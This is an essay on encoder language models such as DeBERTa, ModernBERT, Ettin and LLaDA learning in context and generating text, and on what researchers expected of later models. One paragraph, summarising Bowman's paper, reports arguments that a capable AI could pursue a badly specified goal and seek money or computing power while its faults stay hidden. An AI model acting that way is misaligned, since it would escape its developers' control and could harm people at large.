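*BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* describes a way to generate text with DeBERTa, an encoder that Microsoft released about a month after GPT-3. The method adds three masks to the end of a prompt, fills in the first, adds another mask, and repeats. With only one mask, DeBERTa would tend to predict a full stop, because the end-of-text marker comes right after the mask. The two extra masks leave room for the sentence to continue.

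The largest DeBERTa has 1.5 billion parameters, so the natural comparison is the 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Both models received the same kind of prompts with a few solved examples, and neither was fine-tuned.

| Task | GPT-3, 1.3 billion | DeBERTa, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE (average) | 60.0 | 69.6 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 54.9 | 62.5 |
| TriviaQA (answering without a passage) | 32.1 | 17.9 |
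| Translation (BLEU, average of six directions) | 24.9 | 15.0 |

With a single example, DeBERTa averaged 68.4 on SuperGLUE, almost the same as the full 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 (68.9). It was much worse than GPT-3 at recalling facts and translating. The paper suggests that a masked model can often find a fact in the surrounding text during pretraining, so it has less need to store the fact in its weights. The translation gap may be due more to data, because DeBERTa was trained only on English datasets.

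GPT-3 and DeBERTa differ in more than reading direction. GPT-3's training text was several times larger, but DeBERTa's training repeated its text many times and used 3.3 times as much computation. The comparison used prompts that OpenAI had chosen for GPT-3, which probably favoured GPT-3. It can't show which design is better, but it shows that an encoder from 2020 could already learn from examples in its input.

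Size also seems to matter for this ability. Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025), in *It's All in The [MASK]*, note that it appears only in masked models with at least 900 million parameters, more than twice as many as BERT-large. The biggest encoder that the DeBERTa paper mentions has 10.7 billion parameters, about a sixteenth of GPT-3's size, and accepts only 512 tokens. Researchers who compared the best encoders with the best decoders were therefore also comparing small models with large ones.

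### Instruction tuning for an encoder

Clavié and colleagues instruction-tuned ModernBERT-Large, which has 395 million parameters, on a later and much larger collection of FLAN data with 396 million examples. An encoder predicts all its masks at once, so they kept only examples whose answer is a single token. They also left out MMLU and the other test datasets and limited how much any one dataset could contribute, which reduced the collection to 20 million examples.

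Each training example has an instruction, a text and one mask where the answer belongs. For a multiple-choice question, the prompt labels each option with a letter and the model predicts a letter. This format resembles PET's fill-in-the-blank prompts, but one model learns thousands of tasks and the user doesn't have to train it again. The encoders in Aarab's 2026 comparison of zero-shot classifiers relied on entailment instead.

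Clavié and colleagues applied the same tuning to two other encoders of similar size, GTE-en-MLM-Large and RoBERTa-large. GTE-en-MLM-Large has a modern design like ModernBERT's, but they describe its training data as less varied. RoBERTa-large dates from 2019. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. In the third test, the model must decide whether a sentence describes a harmful reaction to a medicine.

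| Encoder | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | Reactions to medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-Large | 43.1 | 17.2 | 53.3 |
| GTE-en-MLM-Large | 36.7 | 14.5 | 20.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 33.1 | 14.5 | 16.2 |

ModernBERT led RoBERTa by ten points on MMLU, although the two models do almost equally well with ordinary fine-tuning. Clavié and colleagues attribute this mainly to ModernBERT's larger and more varied pretraining data, and partly to its design. GTE's results fit that explanation, but the three models differ in many ways, so the experiment can't separate these causes. It also has no score for ModernBERT before tuning, so the gain from the tuning is unknown.

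ModernBERT also scored higher on MMLU than two decoders of about the same size, SmolLM2-360M (35.8) and Qwen2-0.5B (33.7), and close to the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 (45.8). The scores for the two small decoders come from another team, which may have presented the questions differently. Even so, a small encoder could clearly answer exam questions from instructions, and it scored well above the 28% that the fine-tuned RoBERTa-base had reached in 2020.

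Part of the model's MMLU score came from a bug. Clavié and colleagues meant 20% of the training examples to be ordinary masked-word examples, to stop the model from forgetting its pretraining, but their program gave every hidden word in those examples the same meaningless label. The model scored 43.1 with the bug, 41.8 with the bug fixed, and 37.1 without these examples. The researchers got the same result with several random seeds. They suspect that the mislabeled examples made the model less likely to fit its training data too closely.

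The tuned ModernBERT can pick a letter or name a category, but it can't write a summary. Limiting answers to one token also excluded most newer instruction datasets, which contain long responses written for chat assistants.

### Encoders and decoders trained on the same text

*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest comparison between encoders and decoders. It presents pairs of models called Ettin, with between 17 million and a billion parameters. The encoder and decoder in each pair have the same layers and training text, up to 2 trillion tokens, and differ only in reading direction and training objective.

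The researchers fine-tuned the models on MNLI, the entailment task. They also tested the models, without fine-tuning, on ten tasks normally used for decoders, such as choosing how a text continues or answering trivia questions. On these tasks, the encoders generated text with the same three-mask method as DeBERTa.

| Parameters | MNLI, encoder | MNLI, decoder | Ten decoder tasks, encoder | Ten decoder tasks, decoder |
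|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 79.5 | 77.6 | 35.1 | 36.4 |
| 68 million | 87.0 | 83.9 | 39.1 | 41.8 |
| 150 million | 89.2 | 85.6 | 42.9 | 46.2 |
| 400 million | 91.3 | 88.2 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
| 1 billion | 91.8 | 89.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 |

On MNLI, the 400-million-parameter encoder beat a decoder more than twice its size. On the other tasks the decoders led, and their lead grew from 1.3 points in the smallest pair to 8.3 in the largest. The billion-parameter decoder answered 29.3% of the trivia questions correctly, while the encoder answered only 7.6%. DeBERTa was also weak on trivia questions.

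Weller and colleagues then trained each model on the other's objective for another 50 billion tokens. This did not close the gaps. At a billion parameters, the converted encoder averaged 52.2 on the ten tasks, 6.8 points below the original decoder. It solved 18.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with the decoder's 32.0%. But it did better than the decoder on MMLU without fine-tuning, scoring 37.0% against 27.0%.

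Another 2025 study, by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, found that training a model to predict next words first and masked words afterwards was nearly always better than training it on masked words alone. The study used only 100 billion tokens, and Weller and colleagues think next-word prediction has an advantage when text is limited, because the model learns from every token. Their own encoders predicted 30% of the tokens for most of the training.

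The Ettin pairs rule out differences in data as an explanation for these gaps, but the models in each pair differ in both reading direction and training objective, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. The largest pair was also trained on only a third of the text. The encoders' scores may understate what a bidirectional network could do if it were trained to write, because the three-mask method is a workaround they were not pretrained to use.

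### Writing by repeated unmasking

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained such a network. Their model, LLaDA, has 8 billion parameters and no decoder in the sense used here, because every token can attend to every other. It learns by predicting masked words, like BERT, but the share of hidden words varies. For each training text, the software draws a number $t$ between 0 and 1 and masks each token with probability $t$. The model therefore practises on everything from nearly complete texts to nearly empty ones. Training minimises

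$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{C}}\log p_\theta(x^i\mid\tilde{x})\right]$$

where $x$ is the original text, $\tilde{x}$ is the masked version and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of masked positions. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over training texts, values of $t$ and random choices of masks. Dividing by $t$ gives more weight to texts with few masks, which would otherwise count for little because they have few words to predict. With this weighting, the loss can never be lower than the average negative log probability that the model gives to real texts. Reducing it therefore pushes the model towards a proper probability distribution over whole texts, which BERT's training does not do.

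To answer a request, LLaDA starts with the request followed by a row of masks. Suppose there are 64 masks and eight steps. In the first step, it predicts all 64 words, keeps the eight with the highest probability and masks the other 56 again. In the second, it predicts those 56 using the eight kept words as context, and keeps eight more. This reduces the "San Angeles" problem, because if the model keeps "San" in one step, it can predict "Francisco" in the next. Two words chosen in the same step can still not fit together, so using fewer steps is faster but lowers the quality. If the row of masks is longer than the answer, the model fills the remaining positions with end markers, which the software deletes.

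Nie and colleagues instruction-tuned LLaDA on 4.5 million pairs of requests and responses, masking words only in the responses. They compared it with Meta's LLaMA 3, a decoder of the same size. The scores are percentages.

| Test | LLaDA, pretrained | LLaMA 3, pretrained | LLaDA, tuned | LLaMA 3, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 65.9 | 65.4 | 65.5 | 68.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70.7 | 53.1 | 78.6 | 78.3 |
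| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | 72.5 | 79.1 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 33.5 | 34.2 | 47.6 | 59.8 |
| MBPP (programming) | 38.2 | 47.4 | 34.2 | 57.6 |

LLaDA also held conversations over several turns and, when asked, wrote a short poem in which every sentence began with C. It was unusually good at working backwards. Given a line from a famous Chinese poem, it supplied the next line 48.8% of the time and the previous line 42.4% of the time. GPT-4o supplied the next line far more often (82.7%) but the previous line less often (34.3%).

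The table doesn't isolate the effect of the method. LLaMA 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens and LLaDA on 2.3 trillion, from different collections of text. LLaMA 3 also had reinforcement learning after its instruction tuning, which may explain some of its lead in programming. For a fairer test, Nie and colleagues trained their own decoders on LLaDA's data. The two types did about equally well overall on six tasks as computation increased, but only the models with a billion parameters had identical architectures and settings.

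LLaDA is still the best evidence that an encoder can write and follow instructions if it is trained to. Its main drawback is computation. It can't reuse stored keys and values as a decoder does, so each step processes the whole text again, although one step can produce several words.

Later researchers extended the approach to reasoning and to larger models. *Speed Always Wins* (2025) describes a method that fine-tunes masked diffusion models on worked solutions and then applies reinforcement learning. In *LLaDA2.0* (December 2025), Bie, Cao and colleagues scaled diffusion language models to 100 billion parameters, nearly 300 times the size of BERT-large.

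## What researchers expected of later models, and what happened

Researchers recorded some of their expectations for BERT's successors in essays and papers at the time. They described others in interviews after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The essays and papers are better evidence because their writers did not yet know how things would turn out. Several of these writers foresaw important parts of what happened, though they usually got something wrong as well.

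### An ImageNet for language

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that changed computer vision. A neural network won its 2012 contest by a wide margin, and researchers then found they could reuse the weights of networks trained on it for other tasks, such as detecting objects, sometimes with only one positive example per category. In *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived*, Sebastian Ruder, who had co-developed ULMFiT, expected the same to happen in natural language processing (NLP). The Gradient published the essay on 8 July 2018, three months before BERT's release.

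Ruder compared starting from word vectors to starting from a vision network that can only detect edges. A pretrained language model would start with much more. To continue "The service was poor, but the food was", it must have learned which words describe food and that "but" signals a contrast. It also needs no labels, so it can train on any text. Ruder thought it "very likely" that within a year practitioners would download pretrained language models instead of word vectors, and hoped that this would help where labelled data was scarce.

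The forecast about downloading was roughly right. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) counted citations in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP papers. In 2019, 21% of papers still cited GloVe, a set of word vectors, but by 2021, 46.7% cited BERT. No other paper has come close to that share in a single year. Some papers cite BERT without using it, so the figure measures attention more than use.

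Researchers' hope that later models could learn from very few labels was only partly met. BERT needed far less labelled data than a network without pretraining, but on difficult tasks it still needed thousands of examples, far more than one per category.

Ruder also doubted that language models could learn most common-sense knowledge from text alone, and thought they would need outside information. That doubt now looks too strong. In interviews that Quanta Magazine published in 2025, the computer scientist Yejin Choi recalled that GPT-2 was "near zero" on common sense and GPT-3 about two-thirds good. Both models learned from text, and GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger.

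### What seemed to be missing

In January 2019, Yogatama and colleagues drew up a list of what models like BERT lacked. Their experiments had shown that BERT needed many labelled examples for each task and forgot old tasks while learning new ones. They called for:

- better methods of continual learning, which means learning new tasks without losing old ones;
- a memory component that adapts quickly to new kinds of text;
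- meta-learning, which means training a model so that a few updates to its weights are enough for a new task;
- better curricula, meaning the order in which a model receives its training examples.

They also blamed the separate parts that models needed for each task, such as BERT's output layer. In theory, they wrote, a perfect language model could do any language task phrased as a question. They therefore expected better generative language models to drive progress towards general linguistic ability.

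This was a good forecast to make 16 months before GPT-3. The list of missing components has held up less well, because the most influential later models got around some of these problems without solving them. GPT-3's developers described its use of examples in the input as a form of meta-learning, but this doesn't change the model's weights. Using examples this way therefore can't make the model forget earlier tasks, though fine-tuning it still can.

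Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, criticised how researchers measured progress. The usual procedure was to pretrain a network on any amount of text, fine-tune it on a benchmark's training examples, and test it on examples from the same source. Linzen objected that this procedure rewarded models for learning quirks of a dataset, such as the association between the word "not" and contradictions, and did not account for how much text a model had needed.

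The amount of pretraining text was growing fast. Linzen estimated how many words each model was pretrained on, and estimated that a person is exposed to fewer than 100 million words before adulthood.

| Model | Date | Words of pretraining text | Multiple of 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | October 2018 | 3.3 billion | 33 |
| XLNet | June 2019 | 13 billion | 130 |
| RoBERTa | July 2019 | 28 billion | 280 |
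| T5 | October 2019 | 130 billion | 1,300 |

T5 scored about 20 points higher than BERT on SuperGLUE, which Linzen attributed mainly to scale rather than new modelling ideas. Linzen worried that large transformers might work well only with far more text than any person sees, in which case research would be moving in a direction unrelated to the goal of learning language as people do. Children also see and touch the world, as people commonly reply, but Linzen doubted that any plausible amount of such experience could make up for the difference between 50 million words and 130 billion.

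Linzen wanted leaderboards on which every model was pretrained on the same text, with fewer than 100 million words on some leaderboards. Models would learn each language separately, without learning English first. Experts would write the tests, nobody would fine-tune models on the benchmark itself, and models would get credit for learning a task from minimal instruction.

Researchers soon took up the last two proposals. GPT-3 came out the same month, and its developers tested it without any fine-tuning, using instructions and a few examples. But the leading models were trained on more text, not less. Meta trained LLaMA 3 on 15 trillion tokens, on the order of a hundred times as much text as was used for T5. Linzen's complaint was that such models were poor models of human learning, and nothing that happened later contradicts it. Linzen had not predicted that scaling would fail, and said the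 models had considerable value in applications.

### GPT-3's case against fine-tuning

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the May 2020 paper on GPT-3, opens with three reasons to do without fine-tuning.

The most practical limitation was that fine-tuning needed labeled data, usually thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per task. Many useful tasks have no such dataset. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 GPT-3 paper, mentions correcting grammar, giving examples of an abstract concept and critiquing a short story. Nobody is likely to collect 100,000 critiques of short stories, and those critiques would not help with the next task.

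Another reason was that models can learn shortcuts from narrow training data. A large model can learn a great deal in pretraining, but it is then fine-tuned on a small, uniform set of examples. The more flexible the model and the narrower the data, the more accidental patterns the model can exploit. The paper cites Yogatama, McCoy, and Niven and Kao for this, and warns that human-level benchmark scores may exaggerate what fine-tuned models can do.

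The remaining reason was the contrast with people, who need only a short instruction, such as "please tell me if this sentence describes something happy or something sad", or a couple of examples to do a task. People can also switch between tasks or combine them, such as by doing a sum during a conversation.

The existing alternative to fine-tuning worked poorly. GPT-2 could attempt tasks from its input alone, but on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, its F1 was 55, more than 35 points behind the best fine-tuned system. OpenAI's researchers hoped that larger models would do better. Language models had grown from 100 million parameters to 17 billion in about two years, and their prediction error had fallen smoothly as they grew. Learning from the input requires a model to store many skills in its weights, so the researchers thought it plausible that this ability would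 also improve with size.

GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 81.5 on CoQA with no examples and 85.0 with several. On TriviaQA, given no passage, it scored 64.3% with no examples and 71.2% with several, the latter matching the best fine-tuned models tested the same way. It was still weak at judging whether one sentence entails another and on some reading tests.

Of the three reasons, the one about labels was largely right for users, since anyone can now ask a chat assistant to critique a story without first collecting labelled examples. But instruction tuning still relied on labelled datasets and on people who wrote and ranked responses. The model's developer now collects much of this data once, instead of every user collecting some for every task. For sorting texts into fixed categories, fine-tuning on task labels can still be cheaper or more accurate.

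The argument about shortcuts was only partly right. Without fine-tuning, a model can't pick up the habits of one dataset's crowdworkers, but the paper points out that it can pick up patterns that run through its whole pretraining text. For example, when the researchers gave GPT-3 sentence openings like "The detective was a" for 388 occupations, it assigned a higher probability to a male word than to a female one for 83% of them.

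GPT-3 came closer to human learning only in how few examples it needed after pretraining. Its developers, citing Linzen, acknowledged that it sees far more text in pretraining than a person does in a lifetime. They were also unsure whether it learned new tasks from the examples or recognised tasks it had already seen.

#### What GPT-3's developers expected next

In its section on limitations, the GPT-3 paper conjectured that an equally large bidirectional model would do better than GPT-3 when fine-tuned. The Ettin pairs of encoders and decoders later supported this for entailment, though only up to a billion parameters. The paper also described two promising directions for research: building a bidirectional model of GPT-3's size, or making bidirectional models work with few or no examples. Tests of DeBERTa with examples in its input, and later LLaDA, showed that the second idea was workable.

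The paper also says that scaling up text prediction alone was "likely to hit limits". Training weights every token equally, whether or not it matters, and a useful assistant has to pursue goals, not just predict words. The models also have no experience of the physical world. To address these problems, the paper suggests learning the training objective from people, using reinforcement learning, and adding images. OpenAI, which published the paper, used the first two for InstructGPT within two years.

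### BERT as a foundation for everything else

In August 2021 more than 100 people, mostly at Stanford, published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021). This long report introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that learns from broad data and that people can then adapt to many tasks. BERT and GPT-3 are the main examples. The report describes BERT's arrival as a "sociological inflection point". Pretraining on unlabelled text was one subfield of NLP among several before 2019, and the rest of the field built on it afterwards.

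They saw a danger in this because nearly all the best systems now came from a handful of pretrained models, so any bias or fault in one of those models spread as quickly and widely as an improvement. They also remarked on how much research depended on BERT, which they called "somewhat arbitrary". If another team had released a slightly different encoder in 2018, hundreds of papers might have described that model's peculiarities instead.

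OpenAI's researchers built GPT-3 to test whether a model's ability to learn from examples in its input would grow with size, after seeing a weak form of this ability in GPT-2. Bommasani and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they say that nobody had anticipated it in GPT-3, though probably few people outside OpenAI expected it to work so well.

They themselves cautiously expected "steady technological progress" over the coming years because there was so much money to be made. They also expected the gap between companies' private models and openly available ones to stay large or grow, since training was becoming too expensive for universities. This fits what researchers later told Quanta Magazine. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI, who had led the work on Longformer, said ChatGPT made it clear that there was "a huge gap between OpenAI and everybody else". The institute responded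 by building OLMo, a fully open language model released in 2024.

### Whether progress would stop near BERT

Samuel Bowman helped run the GLUE and SuperGLUE leaderboards and often checked new results by hand. He told Quanta Magazine that the prevailing view in those years was that "Transformers aren't going to get much better than BERT without new breakthroughs." He came to doubt this because so many of the winning entries used old or simple ideas on a larger scale.

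If researchers held that view, results contradicted it almost at once. RoBERTa, which used BERT's architecture, beat BERT by more than 15 points on SuperGLUE, and T5 came within half a point of human performance. But Bowman described this assumption from memory about six years later, and people tend to remember the beliefs that events proved wrong. A record from before ChatGPT would be better evidence of what researchers thought.

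Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed NLP researchers in May and June 2022 for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They asked respondents whether they agreed with a series of statements, and then to estimate what share of their colleagues would agree. The results cover the 327 respondents who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of all researchers who met that criterion.

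| Statement, shortened | Agreed (%) | Average prediction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 17 | 47 |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72 | 58 |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88 | 65 |
| NLP should make more use of insights from neighbouring sciences | 82 | 53 |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51 | 49 |
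| Tests that use only text can measure understanding | 36 | 47 |

Respondents predicted that 47% of their colleagues believed in scaling, but only 17% did, the largest gap in the survey. They underestimated support for older ideas, with average predictions 12 to 19 points too low. Half agreed that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as grammar or word senses, and 51% said the same of strong built-in assumptions designed by experts.

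Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of large models gave a false picture of what researchers believed. Some of the gap may also come from respondents who were unsure of their colleagues' views rather than mistaken about them. Respondents predicted by choosing one of five bands, each 20 points wide, and someone with no idea would probably choose the middle one. Every average in the table's last column is in or near that band, between 47% and 65%.

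The sample was also skewed. Of the respondents, 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of members of the field's main association, 73% worked in academia, and three quarters used Twitter. Researchers in industry, who built most of the large models, had less weight in the results than their influence would suggest.

ChatGPT came out five months after the survey closed. The success of chat assistants made the scaling statement, which 17% had agreed with, more plausible and the statement about linguistic structure less plausible, but it did not settle either one. The scaling statement covered any important problem, using only established techniques and whatever computing power might exist this century, so one important problem that needed a new idea would make it false. The statement about linguistic structure would be true if even one problem needed grammar.

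In the survey, 57% of respondents agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards artificial general intelligence, and 73% thought it plausible that automation through AI could change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution had. These answers do not show that most researchers expected progress to stop, though 30% expected funding and jobs in NLP to fall by at least half within ten years. The survey also asked where the most influential advances of the next decade would come from. The largest group, 33%, chose better ways of formulating problems and designing tasks, although respondents had expected hardware and data scaling to be the most popular answer.

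The typical respondent seems to have thought that large models were making real progress, that the field was spending too much effort on them, and that they would eventually need to be supplemented with other ideas. This view is much more moderate than the one Bowman recalls.

### Old failures and new models

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Bowman argued that researchers were not keeping up with what their own systems could do. He uses "underclaiming" for statements that make the best current models seem less capable than they are. Much of it came from careless citation, and the best example is how papers cited Jia and Liang's 2017 test, which added distracting sentences to SQuAD paragraphs. Later models did much better on both versions of the test.

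| System | Year | Ordinary SQuAD | Harder version | Easier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, several models combined | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

Scores on the harder version rose from 39 to 69 out of 100 in two years. The distracting sentences still lowered XLNet's score by 20 points, so the weakness remained. But Bowman found that papers kept citing the 2017 result as if it described current systems, often without naming the model that had failed, ReasoNet, which had no pretraining.

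One of Bowman's examples is Linzen's paper, which cites the 2017 test for the claim that "current deep learning systems" behave unpredictably on unfamiliar data. The criticism of that citation is fair, but the claim had better support than Bowman's example suggests. Linzen also cites HANS in the same sentence, and BERT and, to a lesser extent, RoBERTa did poorly on that test.

BERT caused a subtler version of the same problem, because researchers kept analysing it long after better encoders were available. In Bowman's sample of papers from a 2021 conference, the median delay between a model's release and the paper about its weaknesses was nearly three years. At another conference late that year, it was two years. Some delay is inevitable, because careful analysis takes time and using an older model lets researchers check that they can reproduce earlier findings. But RoBERTa and DeBERTa run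 on nearly the same code as BERT, so many of these teams could have tested a newer model with little extra work.

Bowman proposed that papers reporting a failure say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or a similar one. Reports of success don't need these details, because developers deliberately carry successes over into the next model and try to remove failures.

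#### Why it mattered

Bowman thought that underclaiming would leave people badly prepared for the harms of language models, including those the models were already causing. Suppose a company uses a biased model to screen job applications. If researchers tell the company's managers that the model doesn't understand language, but the managers can see that it does what they want, they will have little reason to believe the same researchers about the bias.

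In the longer term, Bowman expected large effects on education, medicine, law and service work, along with more effective surveillance and misinformation. Even if research slowed, cheaper computing would allow larger models. Governments and researchers would need time to prepare, and they were unlikely to do so while experts told them little had changed.

The paper also summarises arguments that very capable AI could be catastrophic. The organisations that build it might become too powerful for anyone to hold to account. A system might pursue a goal that its developers specified badly or that it learned incorrectly, and it might seek money or computing power because these are useful for almost any goal. These faults might be hard to notice because nobody can easily inspect a neural network's reasoning. Bowman did not call any of the arguments conclusive, but he thought that even a small chance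 of catastrophe justified much more work on safety, and that NLP researchers had hardly engaged with the question.

Bowman expected the upheavals to take "many years or decades", but some came sooner. The linguist Christiane Fellbaum told Quanta Magazine that, weeks after ChatGPT's release, a Princeton student asked for help with one of Fellbaum's papers. Fellbaum leafed through it and found nothing wrong, and the student then admitted that ChatGPT had written it.

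#### The case against hype

Other researchers were more worried about exaggeration, and Bowman agreed that it did real damage. A 2018 paper claimed that a system translated Chinese into English as well as human translators, but several later studies found the claim badly overstated. Such exaggeration encourages people to use systems where mistakes are dangerous.

Emily Bender, who wrote the octopus paper with Alexander Koller, recalls arguing on Twitter with people who wanted to use BERT to fill in the blacked-out passages of the Mueller report. BERT would have supplied likely words, which readers might have mistaken for the original text. Bender and Timnit Gebru, then at Google, later wrote a paper with colleagues about the risks of ever larger language models. According to Bender, the paper began when Gebru saw people at Google pushing for a bigger model because OpenAI had one.

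The concern outlasted BERT. In 2023, Choi published a paper showing that the latest GPT models, which seemed good at multiplication, did very badly at multiplying three- and four-digit numbers. People who had done no experiments of their own asked whether the tests were correct, and Choi felt as if the paper had hurt "their baby".

These two concerns are compatible. A statement such as "GPT-4 fails at four-digit multiplication, as of late 2023" exaggerates neither the model's abilities nor its failures. It becomes misleading when someone leaves out the model's name or the date. But events clearly supported Bowman on the direction of progress. Anyone who predicted the future of language models in 2021 from BERT's failures would have been badly wrong within about a year.

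### How researchers lived through the change

Two sets of interviews describe what this was like for researchers. Gururaja and colleagues interviewed 26 NLP researchers for about an hour each between November 2022 and May 2023, and ChatGPT was released just as the interviews began. Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 current and former researchers for an April 2025 article.

Many of the people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed described a cycle. Somebody publishes a powerful method, and many papers then apply it to one task after another. When the easy results run out, researchers turn to the method's faults or look for something new. BERT fitted this pattern well. One researcher said that fine-tuning it for a new task would probably give high accuracy, "And that's fine. That's the end." Another said 2020 was the year when "classification was solved". When the interviewers asked what "solved"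 meant, most people qualified the claim, saying that a model can solve a dataset but rarely, if ever, the underlying problem.

BERT and the shared software around it made research easier to start. Interviewees said that new students could begin useful work in a few weeks instead of six months, and some got top results within an hour. But they also said that because everyone used the same models and code, an error in a shared tool could spoil many results, and unusual ideas took relatively more effort to try. Anna Rogers, then a young postdoctoral researcher, told Quanta Magazine that her group decided to work on BERT "because that's what's trending".

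GPT-3 shocked people who had early access to it in 2020. Chris Callison-Burch tried it on problems from former students' dissertations and felt that work that had taken a student five years might take a month. Christopher Potts gave it a series of logic questions to show colleagues that it had only memorised its answers, but had to admit that it was "much more than a party trick". Others refused to study it because OpenAI kept the model private and charged for its use, and Rogers called such research "product testing for free".

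ChatGPT shocked everyone else in the same way. Beltagy said that many of the problems researchers were working on disappeared "in a day". A week after the release, someone at a leading conference asked whether this would be the last NLP conference. R. Thomas McCoy, one of the creators of HANS, said that a rival project can often make a single paper pointless, but ChatGPT made whole types of research pointless. Some doctoral students formed support groups.

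These accounts are good evidence of how people felt but weaker evidence of what they had expected. By 2025 everyone knew the outcome, and people can easily remember a vague unease as a prediction, or a reasonable doubt as a blunder. McCoy remembers a research team in 2017 dismissing transformers as "a flash in the pan". Nazneen Rajani recalls a reading group, also in 2017, in which the students saw a turning point and their supervisor, Ray Mooney, did not. Mooney agrees that he was unimpressed, which makes that account more credible than most.

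Some researchers also remember later developments as more unexpected than the documents suggest. Linzen said that five or ten years earlier nobody would have expected people to get a language model to do things just by typing an instruction, but Yogatama and colleagues had described something very close to this in January 2019. Callison-Burch doubts that anyone predicted ChatGPT. That may be true of the product and its popularity, but OpenAI's published plans included its main ingredients.

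The sample in Gururaja and colleagues' study is also limited to researchers with at least three publications, which excludes anyone who gave up on the field early. Most of those included were at North American institutions. Several of Quanta Magazine's interviewees, including Bowman and Linzen, now work for AI companies. Linzen remarked that scientific discussion gets confusing when some participants have a stake in a company that might be worth $50 billion.

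The interviewees disagree about how much has changed. Rogers thinks researchers have followed the same principle since the word vectors of 2013, learning from a lot of text and applying the result to something else, and doesn't think language is "done". Bender considers chatbots a dead end. Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues (2024), in *First Tragedy, then Parse*, point to a similar change after 2005, when very large tables of word sequences came to dominate machine translation. They argue that differences in resources are temporary, and that realistic evaluation and the shortage of data for many applications remain open problems.

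Potts used to work a lot on sentiment classification, one of the tasks BERT did best. Potts now calls such questions peripheral because the whole field has moved on to generating text.
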